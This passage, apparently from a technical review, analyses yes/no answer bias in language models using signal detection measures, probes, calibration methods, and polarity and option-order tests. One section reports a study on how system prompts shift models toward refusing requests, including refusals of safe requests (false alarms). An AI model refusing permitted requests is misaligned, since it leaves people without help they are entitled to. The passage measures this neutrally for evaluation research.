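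Villuri and colleagues also built a task on which a small model should have no ability to recover. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model must say whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the correct answer to another item, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUC of exactly 0.500. This removes the plausibility problem of the logic task.

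| Model and task | Accuracy of written answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, logic | 50.0% (always YES) | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B, logic | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maze with 2–3 moves | Always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, maze with 4–6 moves | Always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every maze item, as it had on the logic task. Its margins and activations contained some information about the right answer on items with two or three moves, but not much on items with four to six. The written answers alone could not have shown a difference between the shorter and longer maze items, or between either group and the logic task.

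Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance:

- The model is miscalibrated if the margin ranks the cases well but lies on one side of zero. A new threshold can then recover much of the missing accuracy.
- It is misaligned if a probe ranks the cases well but the margin doesn't. "Misaligned" here means that the direction in the activations that determines the answer misses the relevant information. According to the researchers, recovering it would require access to the model's internals.
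- The information is absent if neither the margin nor the probe does well. There is then nothing for a new threshold to recover.

Real cases can fall between these categories. On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but the probe's lead over the margin suggests that the answer also didn't reflect some available information. In Qwen3-4B and 8B, that lead was only about 0.01. The closest example of misalignment was the short maze, where the probe's AUC was 0.117 higher than the margin's, but even there the probe was far from perfect.

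A finding that a model can't tell cases apart also applies only to the prompt and answer format tested. The probes were linear, so they may have missed information stored in a more complicated form. And a model that can't track six moves in a single step might manage it if it could write down the position after each move. Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the longer mazes doesn't rule that out.

The study is also limited to two synthetic English tasks with exact correct answers, and to models with at most 8 billion parameters. Its method is less suited to models that reason before they answer. The study shows that a model can score 50% even when it can tell the cases apart well, but not how often this happens in large current models on ordinary text.

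### Correcting the threshold without labels

Researchers knew well before 2026 that small offsets could sharply reduce accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 prompted, as was usual, with a few worked examples. On film reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter version was 54.3% accurate with four examples in one order and 93.4% accurate with the same examples in another. One prompt produced too many positive answers, and raising the threshold for "Positive" from the usual 50% probability to the best value, 68%, gave an accuracy of 94%.

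Finding the best threshold normally takes labelled data, which Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their method, contextual calibration, replaces the review with a "content-free" input such as "N/A". A model without a bias should then give each label the same probability. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, so in this case "Positive" wins only when its probability is above 61.8%. In a task with two labels, this is the same as subtracting a constant from the logit margin:

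corrected margin = margin − log(0.618 / 0.382) = margin − 0.48

Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs. This raised the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0% with eight examples in the prompt. The benefit depended on the task. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the 175-billion-parameter version gained 1.7 points with four examples and nothing with zero, one or eight.

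*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) suggests why tasks with two pieces of text are difficult for this method. If the question and the proposed answer are both "N/A", the model may treat them as matching, so the supposedly neutral input favours one label. In the paper's tests on Google's PaLM 2, this pushed predictions towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that answers the question.

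Villuri and colleagues had even less success with content-free inputs on their logic task. The method raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy to only 55.9%, while the fitted threshold raised it to 81.0%. Different placeholders gave estimates of the offset that varied by two standard deviations. They conclude that the offset depends on real content, so an empty input can't measure it. Zhou and colleagues' explanation may also apply, since the logic prompt contains both premises and a conclusion, but the experiment did not test it.

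Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the offset from unlabeled real inputs. They average the model's score for each possible answer over a batch and subtract that average before choosing an answer. *RBCorr* (2026) applies a similar correction to the log-probabilities of answer words, including Yes and No. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes the average from the test inputs themselves, so a model's answer to one item can depend on which other items are in the test.

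These methods need no labelled examples, but they need an assumption about the base rate. *RBCorr* notes that an unbiased model should give the answer labels equal average log-probabilities only if the classes are balanced. If 90% of the inputs are true cases, the model with d' = 2 and a well-placed threshold of c = 0 has an average evidence of 0.8. Subtracting this average moves c to 0.8 and lowers accuracy from 84% to 62%, because the correction treats a correct majority of Yes answers as a bias.

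### System prompts and the readiness to refuse

The evidence so far comes mostly from small or old models whose probabilities researchers could read. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) covers 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It uses signal detection theory to test whether instructions placed before a user's request help a model distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, or just make it more likely to refuse.

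Refusal takes the place of "yes" in this study. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit, and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm. The researchers calculated d' and c from the hit and false-alarm rates. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The 72 system prompts fell into eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases, and each version had three wordings. The ten open models answered 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every prompt.

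Gupta and Tanwisuth compared the effects using partial eta squared, which is the variation that a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that none of the factors explain. The prompt family had a partial eta squared of .286 for the criterion and .080 for discrimination. The table gives the results for different sets of models and requests.

| Models and requests | Prompt family, effect on c | Prompt family, effect on d' | Clarity, effect on c | Clarity, effect on d' |
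|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .286 | .080 | .188 | .014 |
| 10 open models, 850 requests | .360 | .063 | .260 | .002 |
| All 13 models, same 28 requests | .215 | .060 | .098 | .013 |

Clearer instructions made models refuse more readily. The average answer threshold, c, fell from .506 for vague prompts to .363 for explicit prompts with a rule for uncertain cases. Clearer instructions had no significant effect on d', which measures the ability to tell cases apart. Differences between models explained most of the variation in both measures, with a partial eta squared of .914 for d' and .942 for c.

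A small effect can have a large partial eta squared if it is consistent. The average threshold, c, was .553 for prompts that prioritised answering and .302 for those that prioritised refusing, a difference of 0.25. At the study's average d' of about 2.4, this means refusing 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under the answering prompts, compared with 81% and 7% under the refusing prompts. Discrimination, d', changed by a similar amount, averaging 2.46 for the answering prompts and 2.25 for prompts that stressed sufficient evidence, a difference of 0.21. The change in threshold was more reliable because it went in the same direction in all 13 models, while the changes in discrimination varied from model to model.

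The results for the three frontier models are much less certain. Because of the cost, the researchers tested each of them on only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, and only 8 of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d' at 4.08, but the sample is too small to rank the models precisely. The results for the ten open models are stronger evidence that system prompts affect the threshold.

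Refusal is also an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises danger. A model that declines a harmful request but offers a safe alternative has recognised the danger, yet the analysis counts its reply as a non-refusal. The labels came from an automatic process that began with Llama-3.1-8B, which was given only the replies. One human rater labelled 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with the final label on 72 of them. The process gave the same label as the rater to 18 of the 21 replies that the rater labelled as refusals, but to only 5 of the 27 that the rater labelled as safe help. Some of the apparent differences in d' could therefore come from prompts that changed the form of a reply.

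Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether prompts can move the threshold without changing the ability to tell cases apart. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 16, so an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of every text by log 16, or 2.77. Base models shifted by less than that, and most post-trained models by more. Prompt wording can therefore give a model a good reason to move its threshold. However, some of the models also ranked the texts in the wrong order, which no threshold can explain.

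Cacioli found nearly the opposite of what Gupta and Tanwisuth found. In an exploratory test on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a system prompt that encouraged caution moved the criterion by only 0.01 to 0.11 but lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Cacioli's test used the trivia task and measured how well a model's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But the result does show that an instruction intended to change a model's caution can also change its sensitivity.

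Changing the model itself can move the threshold more selectively. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They added a fixed direction to a model's activations to make it more likely to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered one. In four models, this training shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also shifted the criterion.

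Dong and colleagues also found that a model's bias toward one answer can persist when the prompt is reworded. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 answered Yes less often than the situations warranted. They tested some of these 18 further with five rephrasings, and nearly all still answered Yes too rarely. In some models, though, the cause was a preference for the word No rather than caution about acting.

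## How polarity, answer options and order move the answer

A model that rarely answers Yes may need a lot of evidence to say Yes, or it may just favour the word No. An evaluator can tell which by changing the form of the question while keeping its content. The bakery could ask "Is this message a complaint or not a complaint?", which names both classes. It could also ask "Is this message free of complaints?", which reverses the polarity, so that No now means the message is a complaint. Smaller changes include printing No before Yes in the instructions, or putting the message before the question instead of after it. A model that relied only on the message would classify it the same way under all of these changes.

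### How much ordinary rephrasing matters

Answers may vary even when the wording stays the same, because many systems add randomness when they choose each word. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured variation from both rewording and randomness, using eight models, 40 statements and five equivalent ways of asking whether the model agreed. Answers differed 7.0% of the time between two wordings and 4.2% of the time between two identical calls. Rewording therefore added less than three percentage points, and this increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero after accounting for the small number of models.

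A model that answers Yes to everything is perfectly consistent across paraphrases, so raw consistency is weak evidence that the question influenced the answer. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) gave five older models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. The three steadiest models gave their own majority answer about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance from a model's mix of answers, was between 0.64 and 0.67 for these three models, but only 0.31 for the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

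### Two named options instead of Yes and No

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models of at least 8 billion parameters answered about 38,000 question variations on legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral prompt named two options, such as "Valid" or "Void" for a contract clause. Other prompts asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Answering No to the last question means that the clause is valid.

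In English, the plain yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more answers in favour of the second option than the neutral prompt. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "No" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The published counts support only part of that conclusion. The table shows the share of English answers that amounted to choosing the first option, such as "Valid".

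| Model | Named options | Yes to the plain question | No to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

The middle and last columns are both lower than the first for every model, whereas a general preference for No would lower the middle column and raise the last. Braun found an increase in No under the "disagree" prompt by comparing the number of No answers with the number of answers for the second option, although No stood for the first option.

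The "agree" and "disagree" prompts test more directly whether the models favour the word No. A consistent respondent says No to exactly one of them, so the two shares of No should add up to 100%. They add up to 70–80% for four of the models, which is a lean towards Yes, and to 102% for GPT-4o. The yes/no format made all five models less willing to accept the first option, but a general bias towards the word No doesn't seem to be the cause. The neutral prompt also always named that option first, which may have made it more popular.

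Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the two formats on the same underlying facts. One prompt asked for Yes or No. The other offered two lettered statements, one corresponding to Yes and one to No, so the model could reject a claim without writing a negative word. They measured the lean towards No in each format as the accuracy on false cases minus the accuracy on true cases. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

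lean towards No = (1 − F) − H

negative bias score = ½ × (lean with Yes/No − lean with statements)

Suppose a model has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% when it answers Yes or No. Its lean is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If the rates are 75% and 20% when it chooses between lettered statements instead, its lean is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two leans, or 0.125.

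Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. They sorted the questions by whether each model knew the answer, had a wrong belief or lacked the knowledge. On questions where the model lacked the knowledge, the score for bias toward No was positive in about 86% of the 28 model-dataset pairs. The bias was weaker on the other two groups of questions. The models seemed to answer No in place of "I don't know".

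Results from adding an "unanswerable" option support this explanation. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't answer, about 94% of its No answers changed to "unanswerable", compared with 30% to 46% of its Yes answers. But with this option, Qwen2.5-7B also dropped about 60% of its correct No answers to questions it had the knowledge to answer. Supplying relevant text usually reduced the bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased it.

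The lean towards No was smaller when the same claims came as lettered statements. Answering No when in doubt can be reasonable if most of the claims a model is given are false, but that doesn't explain the difference between formats. Just labelling the answers "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" also reduced the lean and improved the scores in most cases, except for Mistral-7B. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found fewer negative judgements with rating scales, so moving away from a binary choice may also help.

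### Which way models lean

No single correction towards Yes or No suits every model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". The researchers turned off written reasoning where they could. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is Yes minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is No, so a model that always answers Yes scores +1 and one that always answers No scores −1.

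The scores ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Size did not predict the direction even within the Qwen3 family, where the 4B model scored −0.57, the 8B model +0.28 and the 14B model −0.39. Among newer commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25, GPT-5.4-mini −0.34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 +0.10. Qwen3-0.6B also answered YES to every item in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, so its lean toward YES carried over to at least one other logic task.

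The benchmark also shows that reversing a question can change accuracy much more than paraphrasing it. Average accuracy for five positive wordings, including "Is it true that...?" and "Does it follow that...?", ranged from 67.6% to 71.4%. For the negated versions, it ranged from 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" to 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?"

Much of this drop came from an ambiguity in English. "Is it not correct that she might be there?" can be a request for agreement, in which case Yes means the statement is correct. The benchmark's answer key treats the question as a literal negation, so Yes means the statement is incorrect. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5% of questions with "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of those with "not correct" or "not valid".

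Sonnet 4.6 scored below the 27% it would have got by always answering Yes. The baseline is that low because 11 of the 15 question templates contain valid inferences, for which the correct answer is No. Its accuracy and share of Yes answers imply that it said Yes to about 96% of the valid inferences and 54% of the invalid ones. The researchers suggest that the ambiguous wording confuses the models, but this pattern is roughly what a model would produce if it took the question as a request for agreement. An evaluator who wants to reverse a question should therefore use an unambiguous word such as "false" or "incorrect", and treat scores far below chance as a sign that the answer key may be backwards.

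### Caution or a preference for the word No

Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to explain why many of their models tended not to recommend a tool. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers for each situation. A rule calculates how strongly the facts favour using the tool, so no person or model has to judge each answer.

The rule places a physical state on a scale where 0 is normal. A very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one is at +3. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3. The evidence for using a tool is the amount by which it brings the room closer to normal:

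evidence = distance from normal before − distance from normal after

In the very dry room, the humidifier moves the state from −2 to 0, so the evidence is 2 − 0 = +2 and the answer is Yes. In the dangerously wet room, it moves the state from +3 to +5, so the evidence is 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is No. For the dehumidifier, the evidence is −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one, so the answers are No and Yes. Answering correctly therefore requires using the state of the room as well as what each tool does.

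For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of Yes answers at each level of evidence:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (evidence − τ)))

In FLIPACT, the slope a measures sensitivity and corresponds to d'. The counterpart of c is τ, the level of evidence at which the curve reaches 50%. A model with a positive τ answers Yes less often than the rule warrants.

The models mostly responded to whether a tool helped, not how much. Among the 21 models with a well-determined τ, the median share of Yes answers was 13% at −1, 40% at 0, 43% at +1 and 46% at +3. At 0, a tool slightly overshoots and leaves the room no closer to normal. Nine of the 21 never reached 50% at any level, so their τ comes from extending the curve beyond the tested levels. Dong and colleagues therefore rely more on τ's sign and the ranking of models than on its exact value.

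To test for a preference between the answer words, they replaced "Is using the tool a wise choice?" with three reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" No now means that the person should use the tool. Let t be the model's real threshold for recommending action and b its preference for No. The preference makes the model look more cautious under the original question and less cautious under a reversed one:

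τ with the original question = t + b

τ with a reversed question = t − b

Adding the two cancels b, and subtracting them cancels t:

t = ½ × (original τ + reversed τ)

b = ½ × (original τ − reversed τ)

Almost all of Qwen3.5-27B's apparent caution came from a preference for the word "No". Its original τ was +3.07 and its average reversed τ was −3.41. The real threshold is therefore (3.07 − 3.41) / 2 = −0.17, and the preference for "No" is (3.07 + 3.41) / 2 = 3.24.

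| Model | Original τ | Reversed τ | Real threshold t | Preference for No b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | +0.32 | +0.92 | +0.62 | −0.30 |

The reversed column follows from the published values of t and b. Values beyond ±3 are outside the range of evidence tested, so only their sign is reliable.

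Dong and colleagues ran the reversed questions on 16 of the 44 models. A preference for answering No explained the caution of Qwen3.5-4B, 9B and 27B and GLM-4-32B. Seven others stayed cautious under all three reversed questions: Yi-1.5-34B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-3-27B, phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B. The threshold for action better explains their caution.

The remaining five models are less clear cases, although the researchers also count them as cautious. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B changed sign under one reversed question. For Qwen3-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-3-12B, the curve did not fit properly under at least two of the three. Qwen3-8B's estimated preference for No (1.39) was larger than its estimated threshold (0.95), so calling it cautious is questionable.

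The Qwen3.5 and GLM results can't be explained by the fact that "wise" and "mistake" are not exact opposites. A harmless but pointless action could reasonably be called neither, but half of the questions describe actions that the rule rejects, many of them plainly harmful. These four models answered Yes to only 15–20% of the "wise" questions and, with one exception, 9–26% of the reversed questions, which ask whether the action was unwise or a mistake. Phi-4, Mistral-Small-24B and the three Gemma models that stayed cautious answered Yes to 19–36% of the "wise" questions and 75–90% of the reversed ones.

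The method also passed a check on JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of a word. JEV doesn't choose between answer words, so it can't have a bias toward one, and b should be close to zero. The estimate was −0.20 ± 0.24.

The five rephrasings that left nearly all of the models cautious could not have distinguished real caution from a preference for answering No. All five were positive questions, such as whether the tool was "appropriate", so No meant "don't use it" in every version, and either tendency would have produced equally stable answers.

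Reversing the question also helps interpret the experiment that trained models to imitate altered copies of themselves. On FLIPACT, most of the resulting shift changed direction when the researchers reversed the question, so the training had mainly made the models more likely to say Yes. That doesn't explain the whole effect, because on two tests of tool use that don't ask for Yes or No, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B became more likely to act than copies that had learned only to favour Yes.

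Written reasoning improved sensitivity in the four tested models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, but in none of the larger ones. In several larger models it lowered τ instead, for instance from 2.67 to 1.57 in Qwen3.5-27B.

### Moral questions

On moral questions, a model's tendency to answer No can reverse its advice when the question is reworded. 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are in a meeting. If the model answers No both when asked whether you should leave to help and when asked whether you should stay instead, its advice is contradictory.

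In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found this pattern in most of the models they tested, but not in people. They found a separate tendency to endorse inaction, which was stronger in the models than in people. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without chat training had neither. Chat training can't explain every bias towards one answer, though, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already favoured YES in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

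A preference for the word No can be mistaken for a bias towards inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you ask, while in the other version the friend will do it unless you intervene. Answering No to both leads to opposite outcomes for the deer, and Lee and colleagues count it as a bias towards inaction. The rate of such answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. But No always means inaction in this design, so a preference for the word would produce the same result. The rates also overstate how common the pattern is in general, because the researchers selected dilemmas likely to reveal it. The average was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the full set.

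### The order of the options

The order of the answer options can also bias the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the effect of option order from the effect of the answer word in ten frontier models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Half of the prompts listed Yes first, and the other half listed No first.

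Huang compared how often a model endorsed the action when this required saying Yes and when it required saying No. With Yes printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed it 91 percentage points less often when it had to say Yes, a contrast of −0.91. Huang's estimates imply a contrast of −0.49 with No printed first. The same arithmetic as in FLIPACT separates the two effects:

word effect = ½ × (−0.91 − 0.49) = −0.70

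position effect = ½ × (−0.91 + 0.49) = −0.21

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore biased strongly towards No and less strongly towards whichever option came last. In this test, both Gemini configurations were biased towards the first option, while every Claude configuration with a sizable position effect was biased towards the last.

Huang then replaced Yes and No with A and B and varied which letter meant which verdict. This revealed a preference for the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no word effect in the yes/no test (−0.03) but a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict in the letter test. This preference also appeared with other labels and at every level of reasoning.

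This preference for the affirmative verdict should normally show up in the yes/no test, because Yes is both a word and that verdict. Huang describes it as hidden there, so either a bias against the word Yes cancelled it or the preference is much weaker when the options are Yes and No. In both cases, replacing the words with letters would have made GPT-5.6-Luna more biased, although similar changes helped most of the models Song and colleagues tested.

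Newer models were not consistently less biased. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable effect, although every effect was small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning. Each estimate is based on at most 18 dilemmas, so the large effects are more certain than the small ones.

Labels and order can also change how well a model seems to tell cases apart. When Dong and colleagues offered lettered options with Yes first, the ranking of models by sensitivity stayed close to the original, with a correlation of at least 0.87. With No first, the correlation fell to 0.58. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers in moral tests.

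### The order of the question and the material

*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on whether a word or number was in a list of three or four items. This task has clear right answers, whereas opinions and dilemmas leave room for doubt, which makes some instability understandable. The researchers combined every order of the items with 2,880 prompt templates, for a total of more than 60 million questions.

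Accuracy was high, ranging from 94.7% for Llama-3.2-3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. Still, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered that "East" was not in the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" but answered incorrectly when the list was "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Many questions failed only in particular orders, so this kind of inconsistency was much more common than one would expect from the overall error rates.

About 70% of the questions had Yes as the correct answer, so accuracy hides some differences between the models. Even on this easy task, Mistral-24B's errors leaned towards No and Llama-3.1-8B's towards Yes. The published rates imply that Mistral-24B missed about 2.1% of the items that were in the list, including any unreadable replies, but said that only 0.01% of absent items were present. Llama-3.1-8B missed only about 0.3% of listed items but said that 1.1% of absent items were present.

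Hergert and colleagues also changed whether the list came before the item ("Does the set {pear, plum, apple} contain apple?") or after it ("Is apple contained in the set {pear, plum, apple}?"). Some models did much better with the item first, and others did much better with the list first. The latter result may be surprising, because these models process text from left to right and can compare each entry with the item as they go if the item comes first.

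The rest of the wording was just as hard to optimise for all models at once. Of the 480 templates that asked about the list in a single sentence, none got perfect answers from all seven models. Most of those that got perfect answers from any model did so from only one or two.

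## Replacing the yes/no question with a different question

With the bakery's second prompt, "What went wrong for this customer, if anything?", the bakery has to infer the yes/no answer from the model's reply. An evaluator can also replace a yes/no question with a request for a rating, or show the model two items and ask which one fits better. Scores often rise after these changes. But the new question may be easier to answer by guessing, or may test a different ability, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model is better at the original task.

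### An open question instead of "True or False?"

*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) tested reframing on GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021 trained only to continue text. One of the tasks, WSC, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "Mark went to the park with his dog." The usual prompt states that "his" refers to Mark and asks "True or False?" The researchers replaced this with "What does 'his' refer to?" and counted the reply "Mark" as True. They also tried a more precise question, "Whose dog?" Accuracy rose from 50.0% with the usual prompt to 69.2% with the first replacement and 74.7% with the second.

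They made similar changes to RTE and CB, two tasks that ask whether a statement follows from a passage. RTE has two classes, while CB has three, including one for passages that don't settle whether the statement is true. Random guessing would therefore score about 33% on CB and 50% on RTE.

| Prompt | WSC | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt, eight worked examples | 50.0% | 53.0% | 22.0% |
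| Usual prompt with calibration | not applicable | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Fill in the blank | 56.0% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| Open question | 69.2% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Arora and colleagues report that open questions raised the average over the three tasks from 41.7% to 71.5%. About two thirds of that increase came from CB, where the usual prompt had scored below chance.

Calibration, which corrects a model's preference for one label without changing the question, accounts for much of the improvement. On RTE, calibration added 6.2 points and the open question added 9.0, so most of the open question's gain may be a threshold effect. On CB, the open question scored 24 points higher than calibration. The CB result is better evidence that the open question helped the model distinguish the cases, although a more accurate correction might have narrowed the gap.

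The WSC result is harder to interpret because the new scoring rule treats true and false statements differently. The model must name the right person to get a true statement correct, but almost any reply, even nonsense, produces the correct verdict on a false one. A model that always replied with nonsense would therefore get a score equal to the share of false statements, which may be well over half. In another run, with three worked examples and the usual kind of prompt, GPT-J-6B scored 36.5%. A model that always answered True would get that score if 36.5% of the statements were true. In that case, nonsense replies to the open question would score 63.5%, about six points below the 69.2% that GPT-J-6B achieved. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would show how much of the improvement was real.

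Open-ended replies can also be hard to convert into labels. When Arora and colleagues asked what a document was about, the model might answer "journal" when the correct category was "written work". They added another prompt to convert such replies into categories, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### Why a familiar question might help

Arora and colleagues suggest that GPT-J-6B did better with questions like those in its training text, the Pile. In a 2% sample of the Pile, they found ordinary questions about 1,000 times as often as instructions to output "True or False" or "Yes or No". They also found that "yes" and "no" differed greatly in frequency, as did "True" and "False", which could have made the model favour one label.

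The category of ordinary questions includes yes/no questions. For example, "John went to the park. True or False?" can become "Did John go to the park?", which still has only two answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unnatural instructions than about yes/no questions in general. The results on BoolQ, a set of questions that people would naturally answer yes or no, are consistent with this. GPT-J-6B scored 66.5% with standard prompting and 64.9% with the reframed prompts, so reframing didn't help where the original question was already natural.

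The frequency counts don't prove that familiarity caused the gains, since the researchers didn't change the training text and test the model again. But if familiarity matters, reframing should help less for models trained to follow instructions. Arora and colleagues tested this with T0, a family of models trained on many tasks written as prompts. Across seven tasks, the average gain was 2.9 points for T0, compared with 11.0 to 11.9 points for three families without such training.

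The 3-billion-parameter T0 even did worse with reframed questions than with prompts like those in its training. On RTE, a majority vote over several prompts scored 49.5% with the reframed questions and 60.6% with the familiar prompts. The researchers suggest that T0's training may have weakened its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which their method relies on. Either way, the large gains of 2022 are a poor guide to current chat models, which have also had instruction training, so evaluators have to test whether an open question helps a given model.

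### A rating instead of a verdict

A rating can show a weak preference that a yes/no answer would hide. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* compared the two formats in five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models played survey respondents with assigned backgrounds and judged 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They rated their support from 0 to 10 in one format and answered Yes or No in the other.

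The researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and assigned ratings of exactly 5 at random. By this measure, the models supported the statements 74.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% when they answered Yes or No. A preference for the word No can't fully explain the difference, because support was also lower when the models answered with 1 and 0 (65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did).

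These figures don't show which format is more accurate, because the statements have no correct answers and the cut-off of 5 could have been set elsewhere. A model might reasonably rate a statement 6 and still answer No if it treats Yes as a firm endorsement. With a cut-off of 7, the ratings might have shown less support than the yes/no answers.

The study's second task had human ratings for comparison. The models judged whether 213 news headlines were positive or negative.

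| Format | Headlines counted as positive |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 6 | 39.9% |
| Choice between two neutral letters | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (No counts as positive) | 59.3% |

The researchers found no consistent bias in the ratings compared with people's, but the two-way choices leaned towards negative. They attribute the jump to 59.3% to a preference for the word No. Neutral headlines may also explain it. A headline such as "Council meets on Tuesday" is neither positive nor negative, so No is the right answer to both yes/no questions, but the scoring counts that answer as negative for one question and positive for the other.

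Ratings help most when the evaluator has labels for the items. The evaluator can then use the ratings to calculate an AUC or choose a cut-off, even when the model's probabilities are unavailable. Using a fixed midpoint as the cut-off just replaces the model's threshold with the evaluator's.

### Why paired choices produce higher scores

An evaluator can avoid relying on a threshold for answering yes by showing the model one true case and one false case and asking which is true. A general tendency to say yes then has no effect, although a preference for the first or second option can still affect the result. *Explain-then-Process* (2025), a study of grammar judgments, presented sentences in pairs partly because single sentences had drawn too many yes answers in early tests.

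Scores from pairs are also higher for a mathematical reason. If a model always picks the item with more evidence, its accuracy on random pairs equals the AUC, which is higher than its best accuracy on single items under the simple signal detection model. The table assumes equal numbers of true and false cases. The middle column shows a model that leans towards Yes, with a criterion c of −1.

| d' | Single items, best threshold | Single items, c = −1 | Pairs |
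|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 92% |

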